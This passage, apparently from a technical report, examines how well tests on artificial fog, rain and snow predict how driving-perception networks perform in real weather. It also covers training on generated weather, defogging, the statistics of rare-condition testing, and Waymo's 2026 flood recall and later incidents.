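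The finding that fog does no harm is also doubtful. YOLO11m's score rose slightly, from 0.682 on clear images to 0.688 in fog, which Mahin and colleagues record as a loss of zero. Fog is unlikely to have caused the rise. The clear images come from American roads and different cameras, so ACDC's foggy scenes may have been easier. The fog images also contain only 23 buses. The labelled clear images that ACDC pairs with its foggy ones would have made a better baseline.

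There are two other reasons for caution. The study lists 1,661 rain images but doesn't explain why this is more than the total in ACDC, which has only about 1,000. DETR, the only transformer tested, scored just 0.28 in clear weather. It was trained with largely the same settings as the other detectors, which may not have suited it, so its poor result isn't good evidence against transformers.

Mahin and colleagues also tested whether confidence scores were reliable. They grouped boxes by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of boxes that were correct. The average gap stayed below 0.03 for the three YOLO detectors in all conditions. For Faster R-CNN it rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and for DETR from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. A small gap means that the confidence scores closely match how often the reported boxes are correct, but it doesn't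 account for missed vehicles, which have no box.

### What else changes with the weather

Comparing results from two datasets mixes the effect of weather with the effects of camera, country and traffic. ACDC's results suggest that these other effects are large. DeepLabv3+ scored 45.7 in fog after training on Cityscapes and 58.5 after training only on ACDC's night images. Training on one difficult condition may help with another, but the night images also share roads and a style of photograph with ACDC's fog images, so part of the 12.8-point gain probably has nothing to do with weather.

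Even on a single road, other conditions usually change with the weather. Snow comes with winter light and bare trees. Rain comes with darker skies and more headlights, and there may be fewer pedestrians to detect because people stay indoors. A test can balance some of these factors by comparing objects of the same class, size and distance, but it can't vary rain and darkness independently unless the recordings happen to include every combination of the two.

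The missing intensity is easier to recover, at least for fog. As a car approaches a fixed object such as a signpost, the object's brightness in the image moves away from the brightness of the fog. Two views of the same object at distances d₁ and d₂ give the extinction coefficient:

β = ln[(I₁ − A)/(I₂ − A)]/(d₂ − d₁)

In the earlier example of a dark car in fog, the fog's brightness A is 210, and the car's brightness in the image is 184 at 100 metres and 140 at 50 metres. β is therefore ln(70/26)/50, or about 0.02 per metre, and the visibility is 150 metres. The result is sensitive to A. If the software estimates A as 200 instead of 210, β is 0.026 and the visibility is only about 115 metres.

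Earlier methods estimated A first, so any error in A carried over to β. Ding and colleagues fit β, A and the objects' clear-air brightness together, using many objects tracked over several frames. They assume only that the fog is uniform within the stretch of road the car is currently mapping, so β can change along the route. They also calibrated their camera to convert pixel values back to amounts of light, because unconverted values bias the estimate.

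Their method was the most accurate in tests on artificial fog. In real fog, they could judge only whether its visibility estimates looked plausible, for example whether the estimates distinguished thin fog from thick. A roadside visibility meter would provide measurements to check the estimates against. Even without a meter, an estimated visibility for each frame would be more useful than a label such as "dense fog".

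### Fog chambers and sprayed water

In a fog chamber, engineers can fill the same scene with fog of a chosen density. Bijelic and colleagues recorded 35,000 frames this way and labelled 1,500 of them, covering day and night lighting and visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 metres. These visibilities correspond to extinction coefficients (β) of about 0.10, 0.075 and 0.06 per metre. An object 20 metres away keeps 14, 22 and 30 per cent of its contrast at the three settings, so the differences between them are easy to measure.

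In scenes made with fog machines, the objects and the camera stay put, so testers can attribute a drop in the score to the fog with much more confidence than on the road. However, Ding and colleagues point out that these scenes include very few layouts and that nothing in them moves. A network could fail on one parked car for reasons that don't apply to other cars.

Fog chambers are also limited by their short length. In fog with a visibility of 600 metres, an object 30 metres away still has 86 per cent of its contrast, so a 30-metre chamber suits dense fog and close objects. It can't show how lighter fog affects the detection of a car 200 metres ahead on a motorway.

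Artificial rain is harder to match to the real thing because a rainfall rate doesn't fix the size or speed of the drops. A natural drop 2 millimetres across falls at about 6.3 metres per second. If a nozzle releases it from rest at a height h, and air resistance grows with the square of its speed, it reaches

v = v∞·√(1 − exp(−2gh/v∞²))

where v∞ is its final speed and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. After falling 3 metres, the drop moves at 5.5 metres per second, about 12 per cent too slowly. To give the same reading in a rain gauge, the air must then contain about 14 per cent more water than in natural rain. The streaks are also slightly shorter.

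Drop size matters more. If a nozzle makes drops of half the natural diameter, the same amount of water forms eight times as many drops and blocks twice as much light. Smaller drops also fall more slowly, so even more of them are in the air at once. Two rigs that both produce 50 mm/h can therefore give quite different images, so a useful test report gives the drop sizes as well as the rate.

Sprayed rain also usually covers only a short stretch in front of the car. By the rain formula, an object 100 metres away keeps 65 per cent of its contrast in natural rain of 50 mm/h. If the spray is only 10 metres deep, the same object keeps 96 per cent. Such a test reproduces nearby streaks and drops on the windscreen but almost none of the loss of contrast. On an outdoor track, the sun may shine through the spray, which rarely happens in heavy rain.

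### Official and consumer tests

Official tests of automatic emergency braking mostly avoid bad weather. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers these systems in cars and vans, requires a dry road and enough visibility to see the target throughout the test. It sets no performance requirements for rain or fog. It allows a car to brake less well outside the test conditions, but the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy.

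The US standard for emergency braking, FMVSS No. 127, adopted in 2024, excludes testing during rain or snowfall, or when fog or smoke affects visibility. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, required a dry track, no precipitation and visibility of more than 1 kilometre for the car-to-car braking tests it used in the early 2020s. These limits make results repeatable and fair between manufacturers, but they also allow a car to pass without any evidence that its cameras work in the rain.

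The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, measured part of what these tests leave out. In 2021, its engineers fitted cars with a nozzle that sprayed water over the windscreen to imitate moderate to heavy rain. The cars hit a stationary target vehicle in 17 per cent of runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 33 per cent at 35 mph (56 km/h). With lane-keeping assistance switched on, they left their lane in 69 per cent of runs.

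AAA tested complete cars that had to brake or steer, so its results are closer to a safety outcome than an AP score is. They apply to a few models from that time and mainly to water on the windshield. The spray didn't reproduce how rain obscures distant vehicles or the longer stopping distance on a soaked road.

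## Whether results on artificial weather hold in real weather

Engineers use artificial fog, rain and snow to rank networks by how well they perform in bad weather, to estimate how much performance a network will lose, and to make training images. Each use needs its own evidence, because artificial weather could rank networks correctly while greatly exaggerating their losses, and images good enough for ranking might still be of little use for training a network to handle real fog. So far, the evidence that results hold in real weather is fairly good for broad rankings, poor for the size of the loss, and mixed for training.

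### Ranking networks

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) ran the main study of whether networks rank the same in artificial and real weather. They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and scored each separately on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC's photographs of real fog, rain, snow and night. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of mIoU scores, which is 1 if the scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

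| Artificial test | Real test (ACDC) | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All four conditions | 0.76 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 | 7% |

A network's lowest score across the 15 corruptions correlated slightly more strongly with its ACDC score than its mean score did. Two other accuracy measures gave similar results, with correlations between about 0.69 and 0.86.

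Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones for comparing networks with each other. They even suggest that researchers no longer need to photograph bad weather. The result is useful to a team choosing among a few dozen published networks, because a network with a high average score on artificially corrupted images will probably also be near the top in real bad weather.

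The matched pairs are less reassuring, especially the one for fog. The standard fog filter fades near and distant objects equally, which makes it a doubtful stand-in for real fog. The 0.35 is evidence against this simple filter, but the value of depth-based fog will remain unknown until someone tests it. Agnihotri and colleagues plan to add depth-based corruptions to their comparison. The low figure for night is easier to explain, because the brightness filter makes photographs lighter.

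Artificial weather doesn't seem to need to look realistic for its ranking of networks to hold in real weather. The snow filter leaves the ground bare and its images look unlike real snow, yet snow had the highest correlation. Frost, which covers parts of the image with ice crystals, tracked results in real fog better than artificial fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and fog may affect networks in similar ways. But *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for networks that count people in crowds, warns that two corruptions can rank networks alike and still make them fail for different reasons. Ice hides whatever is behind it, while fog hides what is far away. A frost test might identify the networks that do well in fog, but it couldn't show at what distance they stop detecting a car.

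### How much weight the correlations can bear

The study lists 26 combinations of backbone and architecture trained on Cityscapes. If these were independent data points, the 95 per cent interval around the fog correlation would run from about −0.04 to 0.65, so there might be no relation. The interval for frost and fog would run from 0.40 to 0.85. Because the two intervals overlap, frost's advantage is less certain than it appears.

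The networks are not independent either. Six are different sizes of SegFormer, five are sizes of InternImage, and eleven use a ResNet backbone. Related networks share a design and usually a training recipe, so they tend to get similar scores in both tests. If the seven architectures on the list counted as seven independent data points, the interval around the overall correlation of 0.76 would run from about 0.01 to 0.96.

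There is also a possible common cause. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, from the same research group, reports that networks with higher scores on clean images generally have higher scores on damaged ones. A better network may simply do better at everything, in which case the ordinary Cityscapes score might rank networks for real weather about as well as the corruptions do. A partial correlation would test this by removing the influence of the clean score:

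r = (r_as − r_ac·r_sc)/√((1 − r_ac²)(1 − r_sc²))

Scores on ACDC and scores on artificial damage have a correlation of 0.76, but both may also correlate with the clean score. Suppose each had a correlation of 0.8 with the clean score (an invented figure). Controlling for the clean score would then reduce the 0.76 to (0.76 − 0.8²)/(1 − 0.8²), or 0.33. Agnihotri and colleagues don't make this correction, so their study can't show how much a test on artificial damage adds to a clean test.

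A correlation across old and new designs is also weak evidence about which of two similar models will do better in real weather. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. On driving videos with artificial rain, snow, darkness or fog, MiniCPM-V 4.5 scored higher than a Cosmos-Reason2 model of the same size in all four conditions, by roughly 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points. On videos of the real conditions, Cosmos-Reason2 scored higher in all four. The artificial and real sets contain different videos and different questions, so the weather may not be the only reason for the reversal. Still, the reversal suggests that a lead of two or three points in artificial weather is a poor basis for choosing a model.

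Nobody has published a comparable study of object detectors. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tests segmentation networks in real bad weather, but it tests its 61 detectors only on artificially damaged images. Trusting a ranking of detectors from such images therefore depends mostly on assuming that detectors behave like segmentation networks.

### Predicting the size of the loss

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it would still be 0.76 if every ACDC score were half as high. A network could lose 10 points in artificial snow and 40 in real snow, and the ranking study would not reveal it. *Failure or Drift?* (2026), a study of software that works out a camera's position from its images, assesses artificial damage by whether methods fail in the same way and rank in the same order as in real conditions. It explicitly doesn't require the errors to match in size.

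Measured losses for Faster R-CNN in rain vary widely. Halder and colleagues found that the detector lost somewhere between 12 and 25 per cent of its clear-weather score in artificial rain at 200 mm/h. They also tested this design on 1,000 clear and 1,000 rainy photographs from nuScenes, where AP fell from 19.5 to 10.1, a loss of 48 per cent. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images from BDD100K and found almost no loss in rain, with an AP of 27.8 on clear images and 27.6 on rainy ones.

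Two datasets of real rain images gave losses of 1 and 48 per cent for the same type of detector. Michaelis and colleagues explain that BDD100K's "rainy" images often show only a wet road. Halder and colleagues tested on roads and cameras unlike those in the training images, and their clear and rainy frames show different scenes, so some of the 48 per cent probably has nothing to do with rain. Neither dataset records the rainfall for each image, so the loss in artificial rain at 200 mm/h, or at any other rate, cannot be compared with the loss in real rain at the same rate.

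To check properly whether the results hold in real weather, engineers could measure the visibility or rainfall in real labelled images, add artificial weather of the same strength to clear images of the same roads, and compare how much the network's performance drops in each case. Fog is a good place to start because software can estimate visibility from the images.

Matching the appearance of real weather is easier but proves less. *CrowdCC* adjusted its artificial rain and snow until two image statistics for each kind of weather fell within the middle 80 per cent of values from real photographs. The paper states that this doesn't test whether rankings carry over to real weather. *RealWeather* (2026) describes a video model that adds drops on the windscreen, wiper effects, splashes and reflections from wet roads, most of which simple filters leave out. Including these effects should make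 a test more complete, but a convincing artificial image of a wet windscreen could still be much easier or harder for a network than a real image.

### Training on repainted images

Training raises a different question, because images can improve a network without looking like weather at all. In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues added copies of the training images repainted in the styles of artworks. On Cityscapes, this raised Faster R-CNN's average AP under the 15 corruptions from 12.2 to 17.2 and left the clean score almost unchanged, at 36.3 instead of 36.4. They repeated the experiment with real photographs from BDD100K:

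| BDD100K test images | AP, ordinary training | AP with repainted images added |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 27.8 | 27.7 |
| Rainy | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Snowy | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| Day | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Night | 21.5 | 22.5 |

Training that gained 5 points on artificial damage gained only 0.4 in real rain. That comparison is a little unfair, because the detector had lost only 0.2 points in rain before the training. The share of the loss that the training recovered is more informative, and it was 21 per cent on artificial damage, 14 per cent in real snow and 12 per cent at night. The benefit carried over to real conditions but was weaker, although gains of about half a point are small enough that another training run might change them.

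### Training on rendered rain

Halder and colleagues trained on the weather itself. When they trained networks from scratch on rainy images, the training failed to converge. They instead took networks already trained on clear images and gave them extra training on heavier and heavier artificial rain, with 1,000 images each at 25, 50, 75 and 100 mm/h. They then tested the networks on real photographs from nuScenes:

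| Task | Clear, before | Clear, after | Rain, before | Rain, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (mAP) | 19.5 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Segmentation (AP) | 40.8 | 39.0 | 18.7 | 25.6 |

Training on artificial rain raised the segmentation score in real rain by 7 points, but the researchers measured this on 25 images they had labelled themselves. The gain is also surprisingly large, since the same training raised the score by only 2 points, from 52 to 54, in artificial rain of 100 mm/h, the kind the network was trained on. The choice of images may explain part of the gain in real rain.

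The detection result is based on 1,000 rainy images and is more dependable, though smaller. Detection also improved by 0.6 points in clear weather, so some of the 1.5-point gain in rain may come from extra training in general. Giving a second copy of the detector the same amount of extra training on clear images would have separated the two effects.

### Newer tests with real fog and generated weather

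A much larger experiment found no direct benefit from training on synthetic fog. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, trained Faster R-CNN on three versions of 270,000 images from Waymo's public dataset. The first was clear, the second had fog with a visibility of 150 metres, and the third had fog with visibilities from 50 to 300 metres. They trained the network three times on each version and tested it on 1,140 photographs of real fog from Bijelic and colleagues' dataset.

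| Training images | mAP in real fog |
|---|---|
| Clear | 0.065 |
| Fog at 150 m | 0.063 |
| Fog from 50 to 300 m | 0.059 |

The detectors trained on artificial fog did slightly worse than the one trained without it, and the differences were larger than the variation between training runs. Mohamed and Huang repeated the test with an existing foggy version of KITTI, made by a different method. The detectors trained on the clear and foggy versions both scored 0.060, so the lack of improvement is not limited to the fog Mohamed and Huang made.

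All these scores are very low, partly because the test photographs come from another continent and other cameras. A detector trained on roughly 800 of the real foggy photographs scored 0.255 on others from the same collection. Some of that improvement comes from learning the cameras and roads, but it shows how much a small number of suitable real images can help. Artificial fog was somewhat more useful as a first stage of training. Detectors trained on it and then on the real photographs beat the detector trained on real photographs alone by up to 0.012, but only when Mohamed and Huang made each step of the second stage ten times larger than usual. With the usual steps, training on artificial fog first made the result worse.

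The experiment also tested whether fog that looks better to people trains better detectors. In 440 comparisons, 22 people preferred the new fog to the older KITTI version 93 per cent of the time. But detectors trained on the older fog and then on real fog had an average score of 0.279, compared with 0.259 or 0.272 for those that started with the new fog. The scores varied too much between runs to show that the older fog is better, but there is no sign that the more realistic fog helps.

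Similar problems have arisen with generated weather. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, built a system at Bosch that edits real photographs taken in clear conditions to show fog, rain, snow or night. They trained the editing network mainly on pairs of scenes from the CARLA simulator, some of which a diffusion model had made more realistic. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained segmentation network and tested it on ACDC's real images. The table shows mIoU, averaged over ten runs.

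| Added to the clear training images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 |
| Simple image effects | 83.3 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 60.6 |
| Simple effects and generated weather | 83.4 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 60.5 |
| Real bad-weather images | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 |

In snow, real images added 5.6 points and the generated set added 0.9. The generated set did best at night, where it provided more than half the gain available from real images, but simple effects such as colour shifts, blur and overlays did just as well. Shapiro and colleagues report an overall gain of 1.4 points, the largest part of which came from clear weather, where the score rose from 78.6 to 81.7. In their detection tests, the system performed best without the diffusion model.

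Unrealistic weather may explain only part of the gap. Shapiro and colleagues point out that the generated images are edits of photographs already in the network's training data, while the real ones contain new vehicles, people and street layouts. Fog also left little room for improvement, because the network scored higher on ACDC's foggy images than on its clear ones.

He et al. had a better result with question answering. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model, on videos with artificial damage, and its accuracy on real night, rain, snow and fog rose from 76.7 to 81.1 per cent. In another experiment, they trained the model on damaged videos with guidance from a version of itself that received the undamaged ones, and accuracy rose from 78.1 to 80.4 per cent. Both methods also train the model on this style of question, which could account for some of the gain. Answering questions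 about a video is also a different task from drawing a box around a faint car.

### A separate network for each fog density

If one network can't cope with every condition, a car could carry several and switch between them. Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, trained five copies of the YOLOv12m detector on Waymo images, one with clear images and four with different densities of artificial fog. In the thickest fog, recall rose from 0.076 for the clear-trained copy to 0.232 for the copy trained at that density. They present this as evidence for specialised networks, but the results for the other copies point another way:

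| Visibility in the training images | Recall on clear images | Recall at 25 m visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.363 | 0.076 |
| 100 m | 0.346 | 0.225 |
| 50 m | 0.307 | 0.242 |
| 33 m | 0.283 | 0.254 |
| 25 m | 0.224 | 0.232 |

The copy trained on the thickest fog came third when tested in that fog. The copy trained at 100 metres did almost as well there and kept 95 per cent of the clear-trained copy's recall on clear images. Most of the benefit came from training on some fog, and matching the density exactly added nothing. Chaar and Weidl partly accept this and suggest that three networks, for clear air, light fog and moderate fog, may be enough.

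One explanation is that the images with the thickest fog contain too little to learn from. At a visibility of 25 metres, even an object that has strong contrast in clear air disappears beyond about 44 metres. The labels include objects up to 100 metres away, so the network is trained to detect some vehicles that are not visible in the image. For the same reason, no network could have reached a high recall in this test.

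Mohamed and Huang trained a single detector on all the fog densities together, which Chaar and Weidl did not do. In artificial fog at 150 metres, this detector scored 0.3193 and one trained only at 150 metres scored 0.3191. Panwar and colleagues also found that training on mixtures worked best in five of six comparisons on FogDrive, using detectors that take lidar or both lidar and camera data. Training one network on a range of densities therefore looks like the better choice, and the car doesn't have to measure the fog to choose a network.

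### Removing the fog first

Another approach is to clean the image before it reaches the detector, without changing the detector itself. Panwar and colleagues compared this with training the detector on foggy images, using YOLOv8-m on simulated scenes from FogDrive. They tried two ways of removing fog. The dark channel prior, a method from 2009, needs no training. It assumes that almost every small patch of a clear outdoor picture contains something dark in at least one colour, and attributes any missing darkness to fog. DehazeFormer is a transformer trained to remove haze using pairs of clear and hazy images.

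| Method | mAP, 165 m visibility | mAP, 100 m | mAP, 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained detector, fog left in | 0.561 | 0.459 | 0.272 |
| Same detector after DehazeFormer | 0.585 | 0.501 | 0.327 |
| Same detector after dark channel prior | 0.627 | 0.557 | 0.438 |
| Detector trained on fog of that density | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.647 |

The detector trained on clear-weather images scored 0.692 on clear images. Removing the fog with the older method recovered 40 to 50 per cent of the score lost to fog, while training the detector on foggy images recovered nearly all of it, even in the thickest fog.

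The fog equation shows why cleaning the image has limits. Solving it for the clear brightness gives

J = A + (I − A)/t

Defogging software divides both the signal and any error in the foggy image by t, the fraction of light that gets through the fog. At a distance equal to the visibility, t is 0.05, so camera noise of 2 brightness steps becomes 40 steps in the cleaned picture. The software restores the contrast but adds no information about the car. A detector trained on foggy images can learn how a faint car looks and how much noise foggy images contain.

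Making a foggy picture look more like the true clear one also did not always improve detection. Panwar and colleagues trained DehazeFormer further on FogDrive's own images. Its output was then much closer to the true clear picture than that of an older method, the dark channel prior, with a PSNR 10 to 13 decibels higher (a 10-decibel gain means a tenfold smaller squared error). But detection with DehazeFormer was only as good as with the older method in moderate fog, and worse in light and dense fog. The older method produces unnatural pictures with strong contrast, which seems to help a detector. Detection results are therefore a better basis than image quality for choosing a car's fog-removal software.

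The comparison is thorough, but it uses only one simulator. Half of FogDrive's scenes are at night, when the fog equation's uniform airlight is least realistic. Panwar and colleagues say that any result from the dataset needs checking in real fog. The check matters most for the detector trained on fog, because its training images were made with the same formula as the test images. Mohamed and Huang's detectors were also trained on fog made with the fog equation, and in real fog they did no better than the one trained on clear weather.

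### Why training on a test's corruptions spoils it

The 15 standard corruptions are a fair test of robustness only if the network hasn't trained on them. If it has trained on the fog filter, a high score in artificial fog doesn't show whether it performs well in poor visibility or has just learned to undo that filter. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because Michaelis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of distortion didn't improve performance on others.

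Halder and colleagues reported their detector's results in both artificial and real rain. After its extra training, the detector performed almost equally well from 0 to 100 mm/h of artificial rain, but on real photographs from nuScenes its score was still 42 per cent lower in rain than in clear weather. The artificial test alone would have suggested that the detector was almost unaffected by rain.

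Training on the corruptions also undermines the evidence that artificial tests rank networks correctly. Agnihotri and colleagues measured their correlation of 0.76 on networks trained on ordinary Cityscapes images, so it may not hold for networks trained on the corruptions. Suppose two networks both score 30 in real fog and 25 in artificial fog. If one then trains on the fog filter and reaches 40 in the artificial test without improving in real fog, the test ranks it far ahead even though the two are still equal in real fog.

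Information about the benchmark can leak into a network even if no damaged image entered the training set. Developers who try twenty training methods and keep the one with the best benchmark score, for example, have fitted their choice to the benchmark. They can avoid this by comparing methods on the benchmark's four extra corruptions instead of the main 15. Testing on fog from another program is only a partial safeguard, because two programs that use the same fog equation fade images in much the same way.

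Researchers who train on artificial weather can still test fairly if they keep a whole type of weather, a different way of generating it or, best of all, real photographs out of training. For example, He and colleagues trained only on artificial damage and measured the gain on real footage. But real test sets are scarce, and *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they remain small, citing Foggy Driving, which has 101 images. If many teams keep choosing their methods by their scores on those 101 images, the images also stop being an independent test.

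## Rare weather and the limits of test coverage

A set of 101 foggy photographs can show that a network usually works in fog, but not that it fails less than once per 100,000 kilometres of fog, which is the kind of evidence a driverless car needs. Large general benchmarks don't provide it either, because rare conditions hardly affect an average. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the labelled objects in a test set are in fog, and a detector finds 80 per cent of the other objects but none of the foggy ones. Its overall recall is still 79.6 per cent.

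### How much of the risk comes from fog

Rare weather can matter much more on the road than in an average score. In an invented example, fog fills 0.5 per cent of a fleet's driving. Perception fails dangerously once per 2,000 km in fog and once per 100,000 km in all other conditions, so failures are 50 times as frequent in fog. Over a million kilometres, the fleet has about 12 failures:

| | Distance | Failure rate | Failures |
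|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5,000 km | 1 per 2,000 km | 2.5 |
| All other conditions | 995,000 km | 1 per 100,000 km | 9.95 |
| Total | 1,000,000 km | 1 per 80,000 km | 12.45 |

Fog causes a fifth of the failures in one two-hundredth of the driving. If w is the share of driving in fog and k is how many times as frequent failures are there, fog's share of all failures is

wk/(wk + 1 − w)

In a foggier city, where w is 2 per cent, fog causes half of the same software's failures. A safety figure from one city therefore may not apply to another.

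Engineers can allow for this by measuring the failure rate r in each condition and weighting it by exposure, which gives an overall rate of R = Σ wᵢ·rᵢ. The weights have to come from records of where and when the cars drive. Measuring r in conditions that a fleet rarely encounters is harder.

### The rule of three

If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of driving n kilometres without one is exp(−λn). This falls to 5 per cent when n = ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ. After n kilometres without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

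To show that failures in fog are rarer than one per 100,000 km, a fleet must drive 300,000 km in fog without a failure. If 0.5 per cent of its driving is in fog, it must drive 60 million km in total. A thousand cars that each drive 200 km a day would take 300 days to cover that distance.

Software with a true rate of one failure per million kilometres, ten times better than required, still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 300,000 km. One failure raises the distance needed to about 474,000 km in fog, or 95 million km of driving overall.

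These distances are also for fog of any density. If a tenth of it is dense and engineers want the same assurance for dense fog alone, they need 600 million km of ordinary driving. After a software update, kilometres driven with the old version are good evidence about the new one only if both behave alike in fog.

### Why neighbouring frames are not separate tests

A camera can record thousands of foggy images in an hour, but consecutive images show nearly the same scene. At ten images a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves only 1.4 metres between images. A parked van that is too faint to detect in one image is almost as faint in the next, so the second miss adds very little information.

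A standard correction from survey statistics estimates how many independent tests a set of clips is worth:

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number in each clip, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same clip. With 50 clips of 200 frames and a ρ of 0.5, the 10,000 frames give about as much information as 100 independent ones. If the network makes no mistakes in them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 per cent on its error rate. Treating every frame as independent would give a bound of 0.03 per cent, about a hundred times too low.

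Distance driven can also overstate how much rare weather a test has covered. If a thousand cars each drive 100 km on each of the same three foggy mornings in one city, they cover 300,000 km but sample only three fogs. A network that fails in fog lit by a low sun could still show no failures if none of the three mornings had that light.

Counting frames can also exaggerate the danger, because software that tracks objects over time can often make up for a one-frame gap in detection, like the one in YOLO11s's results on KITTI. A more useful unit is the encounter, meaning one approach to one road user or hazard. Testers then record whether the car recognised it in time to respond.

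### How combinations multiply

Fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground can be combined in 9⁵, or 59,049, ways if each has nine strengths. Running a detector on 7,481 KITTI images for every combination would take about 442 million image evaluations. At 100 images a second, one computer would need 51 days. Adding a sixth factor with nine levels, such as the height of the sun, would increase this to well over a year.

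Engineers rarely need to test the whole grid. ALONSO, for instance, tests mainly near the boundary between passing and failing. Another option is to cover every pair of levels from different factors. With five factors at nine levels each, this takes 81 well-chosen settings, and covering every group of three takes 729. Either plan can still miss a failure that occurs only when four particular levels combine.

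Real driving isn't spread evenly over the grid either. Suppose 8 per cent of driving happens in rain, 25 per cent at night and 2 per cent through roadworks. If these conditions were independent, all three would coincide in one kilometre out of 2,500. They aren't independent, because winter brings both rain and long nights, and road crews may stop work in a storm. Engineers therefore have to measure how often each combination occurs, and they have the least data on the rarest ones.

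### Hazards that no image filter adds

A weather filter changes how existing objects look, so it can only test a network on objects already in the photograph. Bad weather also changes what is on the road. People carry umbrellas or wear ponchos that hide their outline, and storms bring down branches. Once snow hides the lane markings, drivers follow wheel tracks that may not match the lanes on a car's map. Ploughs leave banks of snow that narrow the road.

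Floodwater is especially difficult. None of the 19 classes used to score networks on Cityscapes is water, so the benchmark cannot separately record the error when a network labels a flooded street as road. A camera also captures only the water's surface, which may look much the same whether the water is 5 or 50 centimetres deep.

Distance makes the judgement harder. By the formula Vassilev and colleagues use, a car at 64 km/h (40 mph) needs about 83 metres to stop on a wet road, assuming a one-second reaction time and a friction coefficient of 0.25. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pool 10 metres long that begins 83 metres ahead is only about 2 pixels high in the image. Other sensors and a roof-mounted camera can help, but the car has to decide whether to brake with very little information about the water.

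### The Waymo flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept the car into a creek.

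Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems because, according to its filing, a car that detects water on a faster road "may slow but not stop". A perception test would have counted the detection as a success, because the error lay in what the system did next. The filing leaves the cause blank, so outsiders can't tell whether the system misjudged the water's depth or had a rule that allowed it to drive on slowly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is more specific about a separate fault in motorway construction zones, which it attributes to the system giving priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both.

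The San Antonio flood was partly foreseeable. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day. Another empty Waymo had been stranded in floodwater in the city earlier in April, according to Texas Public Radio (2026). GovTech notes that floodwater had also trapped Waymo cars with passengers inside in Phoenix, including during a storm the previous September.

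On the day of the accident, Waymo applied an interim remedy to every car. It uses weather rules and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The filing describes no change to how a car responds when it encounters water.

In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA lists the final remedy as "currently under development" and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Ten days later, Waymo told reporters that it was still working on software updates for flooded roads. The company doesn't appear to have announced a final remedy by late November 2026, although it could have filed an amended report without press coverage.

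### Floods after the interim remedy

The weather rules failed their first widely reported test within weeks. On 20 May, more than 5 centimetres of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo told the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* (AJC, 2026) that the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service sent any flash flood advisory. The company said such alerts are only one of its inputs, but a restriction that depends on forecasts is weakest when the forecast is late.

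An AJC videographer was riding in another Waymo that afternoon, and it got stuck three times. One of those times, it entered a flooded road at normal speed, so it may not have detected the water at all. Later, under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water, although traffic was moving more easily in the other lane. Her account covers only one ride, but it suggests errors of a different kind from the one in the recall.

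Waymo had already stopped carrying passengers in San Antonio when it paused service in Atlanta and three other Texas cities. By 25 May the pause covered six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Service in Atlanta resumed later that month, but San Antonio remained closed, AJC (2026) reported in a follow-up article.

In November the cars made the opposite mistake. During a storm in San Francisco on the 18th, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few lanes still passable. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) also describes a passenger whose car pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half as it encountered flooded streets. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents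 (*Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). The company paused the service at around 11 a.m., after cars had stalled.

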